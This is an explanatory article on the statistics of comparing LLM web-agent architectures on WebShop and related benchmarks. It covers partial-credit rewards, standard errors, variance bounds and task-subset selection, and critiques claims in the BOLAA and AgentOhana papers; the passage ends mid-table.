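# Comparing LLM agent architectures on small subsets of web navigation tasks

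## Web agents, WebShop and average reward

An LLM web agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks on websites. A user types an instruction, such as a request for a certain deodorant, and the program takes one action at a time on the site until it buys something or runs out of steps. Researchers build these agents in many ways and compare the designs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading method. They typically run each design once on a few hundred tasks, average the scores and conclude that the design with the higher average is better. The reliability of that conclusion depends on what the score measures and how much of it is due to luck.

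*Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) describes web navigation as a sequence of decisions. At each step the model receives the user's instruction, the current page and the earlier actions, and it produces the next action. The page may be given as a screenshot, as HTML or as an accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page's text, links and buttons. The prompt template in *RELACE* (2026), a paper on training such agents, has slots for the task, the recent history, the current page and the allowed actions. The model must reason before picking one of those actions. Ordinary code fills the slots, sends the prompt to the model, extracts the chosen action from the reply, performs it on the site and repeats the process.

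That surrounding code is the agent's architecture, or scaffold. It determines how the model is prompted, what is kept in its memory, and whether it plans before acting. Each configuration tested in an experiment combines one architecture with one language model and fixed settings.

### One purchase in WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated online store with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions for it, each based on a particular target product. The store has four types of page: search, results, item and item details. On the search page the agent can only type a query, and everywhere else it can only click. A search returns the top 50 products, ten to a page. Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt and produces a score. WebShop is still in use, and the *RELACE* prompt above is for it.

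*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives its model a worked example of a complete purchase. The instruction is to buy a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin for under $50. The agent searches for "3 ounce bright citrus deodorant sensitive skin". The results page lists a Bright Citrus deodorant by Earth Mama at $10.99, a ginger version from the same brand, and a men's deodorant by Barrel and Oak at $15.95. The agent clicks the first. The item page offers several scents and sizes, so the agent clicks "bright citrus", then the single 3-ounce bottle, then "Buy Now", completing the task in five actions.

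### How a wrong item earns partial credit

Behind each instruction sits a list that the agent never sees. It holds the attributes the buyer wants (short phrases such as "waterproof"), the options the buyer wants (a colour, a size) and a price ceiling. WebShop checks the purchased product against that list:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\lvert U_{\text{att}} \cap Y_{\text{att}} \rvert + \lvert U_{\text{opt}} \cap Y_{\text{opt}} \rvert + \mathbf{1}[y_{\text{price}} \le u_{\text{price}}]}{\lvert U_{\text{att}} \rvert + \lvert U_{\text{opt}} \rvert + 1}$$

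Here *U* stands for what the user asked for and *Y* for what the agent bought. The numerator is the number of requested attributes that the product has, plus the number of requested options that the agent selected, plus one if the price is within the limit. The denominator is the highest possible value of the numerator. The result, *r*, lies between 0 and 1.

The factor in front, *r*<sub>type</sub>, cuts the score when the agent has bought the wrong kind of thing. Without it, plant-based meat could score well against a request for butter, since both may be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two. It compares product titles and categories and takes the value 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. (The paper's appendix seems to contain a slip here. Read literally, its rule gives the target product itself only 0.5, so that nobody who bought exactly the right item could earn full marks.)

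Now suppose the agent in the deodorant task gets it wrong and buys the Barrel and Oak product without choosing any options. Say the hidden list contains one attribute ("sensitive skin"), two options (bright citrus, 3 ounces) and the $50 ceiling, which makes four points in all. The men's deodorant describes itself as gentle on sensitive skin, so it earns the attribute point. It earns nothing for scent or size. At $15.95 it earns the price point. It is still a deodorant, so take *r*<sub>type</sub> to be 1:

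$$r = 1 \times \frac{1 + 0 + 1}{1 + 2 + 1} = 0.5$$

The buyer wanted one citrus bottle and got a two-pack that smells of cedar and patchouli, and the agent collects half marks.

Published examples look similar. In another task from the ReAct paper, the user wants a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. One agent clicked the first search result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps at $85, and bought it immediately. The flavour and pack size were wrong and the price was over budget, yet the agent scored 0.125. The paper gives no breakdown, but one point out of four, halved by the type factor, would produce that score. A second agent, which wrote down its reasoning as it went, found the right product and scored 1.0. In its last written thought, it settled on the pack of 6, but it then clicked the pack of 16. WebShop grades only the purchase, so this inconsistency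 didn't lower the score.

### Average reward and success rate

Average reward is the mean of *r* over all tasks. (WebShop papers often multiply it by 100 and call it the score.) Success rate is the share of tasks where *r* is exactly 1. An agent that buys the perfect item half the time and an item with a reward of 0 otherwise has an average reward of 0.5 and a success rate of 50%. An agent that buys the men's deodorant every time also has an average reward of 0.5, but its success rate is 0%.

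Because WebShop gives partial credit, a very simple agent can earn an average reward in the forties. Yao and colleagues tested a rule that searches for the whole instruction and buys the first result without selecting any options. It averaged 45.6 out of 100 but completed only 9.6% of the tasks. Their human experts averaged 82.1 and completed 59.6%.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In the same paper, a round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on the reward) raised the best imitation-trained agent's score from 59.9 to 62.4 but lowered its success rate from 29.1% to 28.7%. The retrained agent visited an average of 4.8 pages per attempt, down from 9.4. It did better on attributes, type and price but worse on selecting the right options, and wrong options are often all that keeps a near miss from being a success.

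That drop in success rate is tiny, but Lee and colleagues report a clearer case of the two metrics moving in opposite directions. When Gemini-1.5-flash, an older Google model, rewrote each page in a simpler form before acting on it, its success rate rose from 43.6% to 46.4%, but its average reward fell from 0.693 to 0.608. The open model Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Whether the rewriting step appears to help or hurt therefore depends on which metric a paper reports.

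I expect most people who want an agent to do their shopping to care more about success than average reward, though partial credit does separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The reward formula may also fail to track human judgment. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, who all helped build WebShop, list this among its shortcomings in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*.

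### Six architectures

*BOLAA* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tests six agent architectures on WebShop, each with fifteen language models. Its benchmark has 900 tasks, and a later comparison used 200 of them.

- Zero-shot: the prompt describes the available actions in words and contains no worked examples. The program stores every action and the page that followed, and shows this record to the model at the next step.
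- Zero-shot with thinking: the model also writes a short thought before it acts. The thought goes into the record and can steer later steps, but it changes nothing on the website.
- ReAct: this keeps the thoughts and adds worked examples of successful attempts to the prompt. The examples use up part of the context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once.
- PlanAct: the model writes a plan for the whole task before it has seen any page, with earlier successful plans as examples. It then acts on the plan without writing thoughts along the way.
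- PlanReAct: the model writes a plan at the start and also a thought before each action. The hope is that thoughts based on real pages will make up for a plan that the model wrote blind.
- BOLAA: a controller passes each step to one of several specialised agents and carries out the reply. For WebShop there are two of them, one that only writes search queries and one that only clicks.

The two zero-shot versions differ only in the thinking step, so a real gap between them is evidence of that step's effect. PlanAct differs from plain zero-shot in both the plan and the worked examples, so a gap there could come from either.

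### WebArena and Online-Mind2Web

WebShop has only one store and one kind of task. Two other benchmarks are closer to ordinary web use, but both are slow or expensive to run.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working imitations of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online store, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Researchers host these sites on their own machines and can reset them to the same starting state. The team wrote the benchmark's 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates. Each task is graded pass or fail. If the task was to place an order, for example, a program checks whether the order exists. In 2023, people completed 78% of the tasks, and the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14%.

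In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people graded every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. Tasks on live sites can go out of date as the sites change. When the team checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web collection, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

Evaluation costs vary widely. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that ran many agents on shared benchmarks, a single evaluation on Online-Mind2Web cost $171 with one combination of architecture and model and $1,610 with another. The cheaper combination scored higher, 42.3% against 39.3%. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports costs from $166 to about $800 for 300 tasks on a newer benchmark, excluding the cost of hosting the sites. Grading can add to the total. *Back to Basics* (2026) lists $92 in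 fees for an LLM judge on 280 Online-Mind2Web tasks, on top of 10 to 15 hours of GPU time.

Running a small open model at home is cheap but slow. The experiments in *WebChallenger* (2026) used one desktop computer and about $1.15 of electricity a day, but WebArena took roughly seven days and Online-Mind2Web three. At that speed, five runs of WebArena would take about five weeks. Such long runs give researchers a reason to cut the number of tasks or attempt each one only once.

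### Mean, variance, standard error and confidence interval

An average over fewer tasks is less reliable, and a few standard terms describe how unreliable it is. Suppose a configuration attempts ten shopping tasks and earns a reward of 1 on four of them, 0.5 on another four and 0 on the last two.

The mean is the total divided by the number of tasks: 6 / 10 = 0.6. This is the average reward. (The success rate is 40%.)

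The variance measures how widely the individual rewards scatter around the mean of 0.6. It is the sum of the rewards' squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of tasks, which gives 1.40 / 9, or about 0.156. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.394, and is on the same scale as the rewards.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, here 0.394 / √10, or about 0.125. Because of the square root, halving the error would take four times as many tasks, or forty, if the standard deviation stayed the same.

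A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 0.36 to 0.84. With as few as ten tasks, the proper multiplier is 2.26, which widens the interval to about 0.32 to 0.88. The 95% means that if someone repeated the experiment many times with fresh tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The interval for these ten tasks is so wide that the configuration could be mediocre or excellent.

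### Two sources of chance

The ten rewards depend on chance in two ways. One is task-sampling error, the variation that comes from which tasks are drawn. A different ten instructions might have included more easy tasks, such as buying deodorant, and fewer hard ones, such as buying banana chips, which would have changed the average even with the same agent.

The other is how each attempt happens to go. In WebShop, a given query always returns the same products and a given click always leads to the same page. But the language model often behaves differently from one attempt to the next, because developers commonly let it choose its words with some randomness. The agent that planned to buy six packs of banana chips and clicked sixteen might well click the six-pack on a second try, and its reward would then drop from 1.0 to 0.75 under the four-point breakdown suggested above. Live websites add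 more variation, such as pop-ups and network errors. The variation between attempts by the same configuration at the same tasks is called run-to-run variance.

When an agent attempts each task once, the ten rewards reflect both luck in which tasks were drawn and luck in how each attempt went. A reward of 0 may mean that the agent can't do the task, or that it usually succeeds but failed this time. Telling these apart requires running the task again.

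## What a 200-task WebShop table can and cannot show

Salesforce researchers published BOLAA, which uses 900 WebShop tasks, in August 2023, and a later comparison on 200 of those tasks in February 2024. Both papers are too old to guide the choice of an agent today, since the strongest general model in either WebShop comparison is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They are still a good worked example because they report enough numbers for a reader to check the claims in the text.

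### BOLAA's 900 tasks

Liu and colleagues measure an instruction's complexity by counting the attributes it asks for. For example, an instruction asking for a travel monopod camera tripod with quick release that is easy to carry and costs less than $130 has three attributes by their count: "quick release", "camera tripod" and "easy carry". They sampled 150 instructions at each level from one to six, 900 in total, and stopped there because WebShop had too few instructions above level six to fill another group.

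The paper gives one average reward for each of the 90 combinations of architecture and model. It doesn't include error bars or the number of runs in each average.

The table also reports recall, the share of tasks in which the target product appeared in the agent's search results at some point. Recall helps separate searching from clicking. With the plain zero-shot architecture, the open model Llama-2-70b could find the products but hardly ever managed to buy them. Its recall was 0.33, not far below the table's best of 0.41, but its average reward was only 0.012.

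Liu and colleagues claim in their introduction that BOLAA "consistently yields the best performance" of the six architectures. In the table, BOLAA comes first for 11 of the 15 models. ReAct beats it with Vicuna-7b, PlanAct with Llama-2-13b, and PlanReAct with both MPT-7b and LongChat-13b. They mention the Llama-2-13b exception a few pages later.

Six of the 90 printed recall figures also can't be averages over 900 tasks. Each attempt has a recall of 0 or 1, so such an average must be a whole number divided by 900. For example, 0.3929 falls between 353/900 (0.3922) and 354/900 (0.3933). Most likely, some attempts crashed or went missing, so those six averages cover a different number of tasks. The 0.3929 belongs to GPT-3.5-Turbo with BOLAA, the configuration with the highest average reward in the paper (0.6567). A few missing tasks would barely change that reward, but a reader can't tell how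 many are missing or whether they were hard.

### The AgentOhana table

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOhana*, gathered about 42,600 records of agents at work and used them to train a model called xLAM-v0.1, starting from the open model Mixtral-8x7B. To test it on WebShop, they took over BOLAA's six architectures and used 200 of its 900 tasks. These are their average rewards:

| Architecture | Llama-2-70b | Vicuna-33b | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | GPT-4 | xLAM-v0.1 |
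|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0089 | 0.1527 | 0.4634 | 0.4851 | 0.3785 | 0.5002 | 0.5201 |
| Zero-shot with thinking | 0.0102 | 0.2122 | 0.4592 | 0.5058 | 0.4195 | 0.4783 | 0.5268 |
| ReAct | 0.4273 | 0.1971 | 0.5638 | 0.5047 | 0.4377 | 0.4616 | 0.6486 |
| PlanAct | 0.2809 | 0.3766 | 0.4738 | 0.4930 | 0.3604 | 0.7950 | 0.6573 |
| PlanReAct | 0.3966 | 0.4032 | 0.3339 | 0.5436 | 0.4851 | 0.4635 | 0.6611 |
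| BOLAA | 0.4986 | 0.5618 | 0.5342 | 0.6354 | 0.5811 | 0.6129 | 0.6556 |

Zhang and colleagues used 200 of the 900 tasks, and their only explanation is "we serve 200 as a test subset". They don't say whether they drew the 200 at random, took the first 200 on the list or balanced them across the six complexity levels. The choice may matter, since models that appear in both papers score somewhat differently on the 200 tasks than on the 900. They also don't say how many times each configuration attempted the tasks. The table has one average per cell and no error bars, which suggests a single run.

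They draw two conclusions from it. One is that xLAM beats both versions of GPT-3.5 with every architecture. The other is that it beats GPT-4 in "five out of six settings". They add that GPT-4 is better at planning but worse at reasoning, self-reflection and multi-agent interaction. (xLAM also had practice: its training data included 2,063 WebShop records.)

### How widely can the rewards scatter?

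An error bar requires the standard deviation of the 200 rewards, but the table gives only their mean. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, the mean still puts an upper limit on the standard deviation.

Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so *r*² ≤ *r* for every reward. It follows that the mean of the squared rewards can't exceed *m*, the mean reward. The variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives an upper bound:

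$$\text{variance} \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The variance reaches this bound only if every reward is 0 or 1. Any partial credit makes it smaller. (This version of the variance divides by the number of tasks instead of one less. With 200 tasks, that changes the standard error by a quarter of one percent.)

If a paper also gives the success rate *s*, there is a lower bound too. A share *s* of the tasks earned exactly 1. The failed tasks must account for the rest of the average, so their mean reward is *c* = (*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). The variance is smallest when every failed task earned exactly *c*, and so:

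$$\text{variance} \ge s(1-m)^2 + (1-s)(c-m)^2$$

We can check these bounds on the ten shopping tasks from the previous section. Their mean score was 0.6 and their success rate was 0.4, so *c* is 0.2/0.6, or one third. This gives variance bounds of 0.107 and 0.24. The actual variance, dividing by ten, is 0.14, which lies between them.

Now take a published result. Lee and colleagues trained a separate model to rewrite web pages for an agent. With its help, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.666 on 500 WebShop tasks and completed 50.6% of them. The failed tasks therefore averaged

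$$c = \frac{0.666 - 0.506}{1 - 0.506} = 0.324$$

and the variance is at least

$$0.506 \times 0.334^2 + 0.494 \times 0.342^2 = 0.114$$

and at most 0.666 × 0.334 = 0.222. Taking square roots puts the standard deviation between 0.34 and 0.47. On 200 tasks, such an agent's average would have a standard error between 0.024 and 0.033.

The same calculation works for any paper that reports both measures, as *VH-GPO* (2026) does. The table below applies it to three more results. One is from *ReAct Meets ActRe*, in which Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran ReAct on WebShop training tasks with a version of GPT-3.5.

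| Result | Average reward | Success rate | Standard deviation | Standard error on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (Yao and colleagues) | 0.821 | 59.6% | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.015 to 0.027 |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning (Yao and colleagues) | 0.624 | 28.7% | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.017 to 0.034 |
| ReAct with GPT-3.5 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.685 | 40.0% | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.018 to 0.033 |
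| GPT-4o with rewritten pages (Lee and colleagues) | 0.666 | 50.6% | 0.34 to 0.47 | 0.024 to 0.033 |

Yang and colleagues report that 51.6% of attempts earned at least 0.75 and 77.5% earned at least 0.5, which further narrows the possible standard deviation for their row. So 40% of the rewards were exactly 1, 11.6% were between 0.75 and 1, 25.9% were between 0.5 and 0.75, and 22.5% were below 0.5. Given these bands and the average reward, the standard deviation must be between 0.29 and 0.40. The simple bound *m*(1 − *m*) therefore makes their error bar at least 16% too wide.

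That is acceptable for a formula that requires only the average. Zhang and colleagues don't report success rates for WebShop, so a reader can calculate only the upper bound for their table. Because this bound gives the widest possible error bar, a gap that looks large against it is also large against the true one, but a gap that looks small may still prove real once someone has the individual rewards.

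### Error bars on the 200-task averages

At an average reward of 0.65, the variance is at most 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the standard deviation is at most 0.477. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of at most 0.034, and the 95% confidence interval extends at most 0.066 on either side of the average. For 200 tasks, the bound on the standard error is largest at an average of 0.5, where it is about 0.035.

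Four of xLAM's scores are close together: ReAct 0.6486, BOLAA 0.6556, PlanAct 0.6573 and PlanReAct 0.6611. They differ by at most 0.0125, which over 200 tasks equals the reward for two and a half perfect purchases. The interval for ReAct runs from about 0.58 to 0.71 and the one for PlanReAct from about 0.60 to 0.73, so 200 tasks are too few to give the precision that four decimal places suggest. These four scores therefore can't show that PlanReAct is xLAM's best architecture. Zhang and colleagues print the PlanReAct score in bold because no other model did better with that architecture.

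Comparing two averages requires the standard error of their difference. If the two errors are independent, it is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

With two averages near 0.65, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.048. As a rule of thumb, a gap of more than about two standard errors is hard to attribute to chance. Both configurations attempted the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so a paired comparison would usually give a smaller standard error. But a paired comparison needs the reward for each task, which the table doesn't contain.

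Some of the differences between xLAM's scores are large enough to trust. Its ReAct score, the lowest of those four, is about 2.5 standard errors (0.12) above its score for zero-shot with thinking. ReAct is that same architecture with worked examples added, so xLAM seems to benefit from the examples.

The two zero-shot architectures differ only in the thinking step, and the results on 200 tasks do not show whether that step helps. Thinking raises the average for five of the seven models and lowers it for two, but none of the seven differences reaches two standard errors.

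With 900 tasks, the largest possible standard error is 0.017, less than half its value with 200 tasks, and effects of the thinking step become visible. In BOLAA's original table, thinking raises Vicuna-33b's score from 0.136 to 0.205 and lowers the small model FastChat-T5's from 0.397 to 0.283, gaps of about four and five standard errors. For the three OpenAI models in that table, it changes the average by 0.01 or less. So whether thinking helps depends on the model, and 200 tasks were too few to show this.

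The results on the larger benchmark also settle the argument over "consistently". BOLAA comes first with eleven models, leading the runner-up by at least 2.6 standard errors each time, and trails the winner by more than three with each of the other four. Liu and colleagues therefore had good evidence that their architecture was the best of the six for most models, but not for Llama-2-13b and the other three. In the 200-task table, BOLAA leads for four of the seven models, and only its lead with Vicuna-33b exceeds two standard errors when the upper bound on the standard error is used. Its leads with the two GPT-3.5 models are 1.9 standard errors, and would probably exceed two if the individual rewards were available.

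Reporting the standard error takes little space. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on six versions of each of its environments, has a table that gives a standard error beside every average for one trained model. In the shopping environment, the six averages range from 0.26 to 0.36, each with a standard error of 0.05. A reader can see that the 0.10 gap between the best and worst versions is only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Without the standard errors, a reader might look for a design feature that made one version of the shop harder than another.

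### Does xLAM beat GPT-4 in five settings out of six?

The same arithmetic applies to the claim about GPT-4. The table below gives xLAM's lead over GPT-4 with each architecture. A negative number means GPT-4 scored higher.

| Architecture | xLAM's lead | Standard error, at most | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.4 |
| Zero-shot with thinking | 0.049 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
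| ReAct | 0.187 | 0.049 | 3.8 |
| PlanAct | −0.138 | 0.044 | −3.1 |
| PlanReAct | 0.198 | 0.049 | 4.1 |
| BOLAA | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.9 |

Three of the five wins are by less than 0.05, and none of those three exceeds one standard error. The zero-shot win amounts to four perfect purchases in 200 tasks. These comparisons use the widest error bar, but all three leads would fall short of two standard errors even if the rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.29, the low end of the range for Yang and colleagues' ReAct attempts.

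The table supports only the claims that xLAM did better than GPT-4 under ReAct and PlanReAct and that GPT-4 did better under PlanAct. The results in the other three settings were too close to show which model was better.

xLAM's wins in five of the six settings are weak evidence that it is the better model, even leaving aside the small margins. If the two models were equally good and each setting were an independent coin toss, xLAM would win at least five of the six with probability 7/64, or 11%. The evidence is weaker still because all six settings share the same 200 tasks, so if that subset happened to suit xLAM, it could have helped in all of them.

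The claim that xLAM beats GPT-3.5-Turbo with every architecture has the same weakness. xLAM leads by 0.12 to 0.16 with ReAct, PlanAct and PlanReAct, or 2.4 to 3.4 standard errors. With the two zero-shot architectures and BOLAA, it leads by 0.02 to 0.035, which is less than one standard error in each case.

The remark that GPT-4 performs worse in multi-agent interaction also has little support. BOLAA is the only multi-agent architecture of the six, and the gap for it is 0.043.

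Later work counted wins the same way. *xLAM* (2024), which introduced the next models in the series, tested them on about 250 WebShop tasks. Its 7-billion-parameter model completed 41.4%, against 37.5% for a newer version of GPT-4, which the paper presents as demonstrating "superior ability". Each task's result here is 0 or 1, so the variance is exactly *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the success rate, and does not need to be bounded. The lead is 0.039, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.044, ignoring any gain from pairing.

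### GPT-4's planning score

GPT-4's score of 0.7950 with PlanAct stands out most in the AgentOhana table. The next-best score of any model with any architecture is 0.6611. GPT-4 with PlanAct also scores 0.182 higher than GPT-4 with BOLAA. That gap is about four standard errors, even assuming the largest possible standard error, so luck in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation for it.

Zhang and colleagues take the score as a sign of GPT-4's superior planning, but other results make this doubtful. PlanReAct also begins with a plan, yet GPT-4 scored only 0.4635 with it, a drop of 0.33. Five of the other six models scored higher with PlanReAct than with PlanAct.

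The results on HotpotQA, the paper's second benchmark, don't fit the explanation either. Zhang and colleagues ran five of the six architectures on 300 of its questions, which an agent answers by looking things up on Wikipedia. GPT-4 beat xLAM with all five, but its lead was smallest with PlanAct, at 0.02, and PlanAct was only GPT-4's third-best architecture. A general talent for planning should have shown up there too, although plans may be less useful for looking up facts than for shopping.

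For comparison, Yang and colleagues list an average reward of 0.755 for ordinary human workers on WebShop and 0.821 for human experts. Other programs built around GPT-4 at about the same time scored lower than PlanAct's 0.7950. In *AgentKit* (2024), an agent made of six linked prompts averaged 0.702 with GPT-4 on the first 100 WebShop tasks, a subset used to save money. *AgentKit* claims a 5% improvement over ReAct's published 0.666, but the lead is about 0.7 standard errors. None of this proves that 0.7950 is wrong, because the agents attempted different tasks and PlanAct's prompt may have happened to suit GPT-4 very well.

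The standard error can't resolve this, because it covers only chance variation in which tasks were drawn and in each separate attempt, not anything that shifts all 200 attempts together. Such a shift could come from the worked examples in the prompt, which are the same for every task, from a bug in the code that extracts actions from the model's replies, or from a change the provider makes to the model between the test of one architecture and the next. The 0.7950 comes from one prompt and, apparently, one run. Adding another 700 tasks with the same prompt would narrow the error bar without testing any of these possibilities.

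Such shared effects can be large. *xLAM* reports an experiment on 60 tasks in which an agent uses software tools to look up information. When the researchers rewrote the instructions in a different standard format, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 63.3% to 36.6%, while that of the largest xLAM model, which had trained on that format, rose from 68.3% to 73.3%. The gap between the two models grew from 5 percentage points to almost 37.

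Something similar seems to have happened with the two models in the AgentOhana table. *AgentLite* (2024), by some of the same Salesforce researchers, tests a small library for building agents on 251 WebShop tasks. With that library, GPT-4 averaged 0.676 and xLAM-v0.1 averaged 0.524. The AgentLite agent can take a thinking step between actions, so the closest match in the AgentOhana table is ReAct, where GPT-4 scored 0.4616 and xLAM scored 0.6486. The ranking is reversed, and chance is unlikely to explain either gap, since the gaps are about 3.5 standard errors in AgentLite and 3.8 in AgentOhana.

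The two experiments used different tasks as well as different programs. An easier set of tasks should have raised both models' scores, but GPT-4 gained 0.21 while xLAM lost 0.12, so the prompt and the surrounding code are the more likely cause of these changes. On this evidence, xLAM's large lead with ReAct holds for the particular program Zhang and colleagues ran, but it doesn't establish that xLAM is the better model for ReAct-style shopping in general.

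## Choosing the tasks

The AgentOhana averages come from 200 WebShop instructions, but most readers want to know which agent would do better on the full 900, on shopping requests in general, or on web tasks of every kind. The error bar has to cover more uncertainty when the claim is about a broader set of tasks.

### A fixed list or tasks like these

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the broader universe of similar questions. A single average tends to blur the two. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

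If researchers care only about the fixed list of tasks, there is a good argument that task-sampling error doesn't exist, because they aren't generalizing to other tasks. Only run-to-run variance remains, and repeated attempts can shrink it as far as the budget allows. The usual standard error is then too large, because it includes differences in difficulty between tasks as noise. NIST agrees that it overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

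Several benchmarks report error bars on this basis, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a set of 89 command-line tasks), MLE-bench and PaperBench (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). OpenAI also resamples only the attempts at each problem, and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and for differences between scaffolds, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

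A claim that one architecture beats another is normally meant to hold for tasks that nobody has tried yet. Sometimes, though, a fixed list of tasks is the right target. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where a learner only needs to know those answers. A company whose agent repeats the same fifty office chores every week is in a similar position.

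The choice of tasks matters for a claim like that even if the agents' behavior never varies. Wang imagines two models that each answer a given question the same way every time. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Repeating the test would produce the same scores, but the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5 across different sets of 100 questions. A lead of two is therefore poor evidence that the second model is better.

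Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, accept the argument for a fixed benchmark but reject its use for anything wider. They suppose that an agent attempts each of *n* tasks *k* times and has some true probability *p* of succeeding at each task. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, the variance of the average is

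$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{mean}[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

The first term comes from differences between tasks and the second from luck in each attempt. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error for the wider population of tasks is 0.073. Counting only the random variation between attempts at the same task gives 0.020, and treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 0.025. The simulated success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12, and even unlimited attempts at the 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 0.065.

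The formula still assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of real requests. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of one kind of task and 80% of another. If three quarters of real requests are the harder kind, its true success rate is 35%. On a benchmark split equally between the two kinds, its expected success rate would be 50%, no matter how many tasks the benchmark had or how often the agent attempted them.

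Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests imagining that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This assumption is useful, but it fits WebShop only loosely. Liu and colleagues balanced their 900 tasks evenly across complexity levels, a mix that may not match all WebShop instructions or what real shoppers ask for. Every instruction is also for the same simulated store, so an error bar calculated from these tasks can't cover how agents would perform at another store, let alone on a forum or a map.

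*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes this mistake as the fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher varies one thing, such as the list of items a model must count, and assumes that everything held constant makes no difference. The resulting margin of error is only a lower bound. In WebShop, the store is one of the things held constant.

### The finite-population correction

A claim about the full 900-task benchmark is easier to support than one about shopping in general, because the 200 tasks already make up 22% of it. If the subset is a random draw without replacement, its standard error shrinks by a factor known as the finite-population correction:

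$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{900-200}{900-1}} = 0.88$$

Here *N* is the size of the full benchmark and *n* the size of the subset. The factor is close to 1 for a tiny subset, 0.71 for half of the 900 tasks, and 0 for all of them, because no sampling error remains. For an average reward of 0.65 on 200 tasks, the factor lowers the largest possible standard error from 0.034 to 0.030.

The correction reduces only the uncertainty about which tasks are in the subset, not the random variation between attempts at the same task. If that variation made up half the variance, the overall factor would be about 0.94. The correction does not apply to claims about shopping tasks beyond the 900.

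Reducing the standard error by 12% or less won't make a weak result convincing. Even with the full correction, xLAM's three narrow wins over GPT-4 would be only about 0.5, 1.1 and 1.0 standard errors.

The correction also assumes random selection. *Bactrainus* (2025), a paper on question answering, applies it to 700 of 7,405 questions and gets a 95% margin of error of at most 3.5 percentage points. But those 700 are a fixed block from the start of the list, which the paper cautions isn't a probability sample. Running an agent on the first 100 or 200 tasks in a file has the same problem, because the order of the file may be related to the tasks' content or difficulty.

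Tasks also often come in families. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and an agent that can fill in a form with one name can probably fill it in with another. The number of families may therefore matter more than the number of tasks. Miller found that standard errors that account for related questions can be more than three times the naive ones. The finite-population correction must then also be based on families. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), some evaluation designs for coding tasks drew on 29% to 80% of the eligible software repositories, a large enough share for the correction to matter.

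### The same three models on 900 tasks and on 200

Both WebShop tables include Llama-2-70b, Vicuna-33b and GPT-3.5-Turbo with all six architectures. The eighteen pairs of average rewards show how results changed when researchers cut the benchmark to less than a quarter of its size.

| Architecture | Llama-2-70b, 900 tasks | 200 tasks | Vicuna-33b, 900 tasks | 200 tasks | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 900 tasks | 200 tasks |
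|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0122 | 0.0089 | 0.1356 | 0.1527 | 0.5061 | 0.4851 |
| Zero-shot with thinking | 0.0080 | 0.0102 | 0.2049 | 0.2122 | 0.5057 | 0.5058 |
| ReAct | 0.4426 | 0.4273 | 0.1887 | 0.1971 | 0.5383 | 0.5047 |
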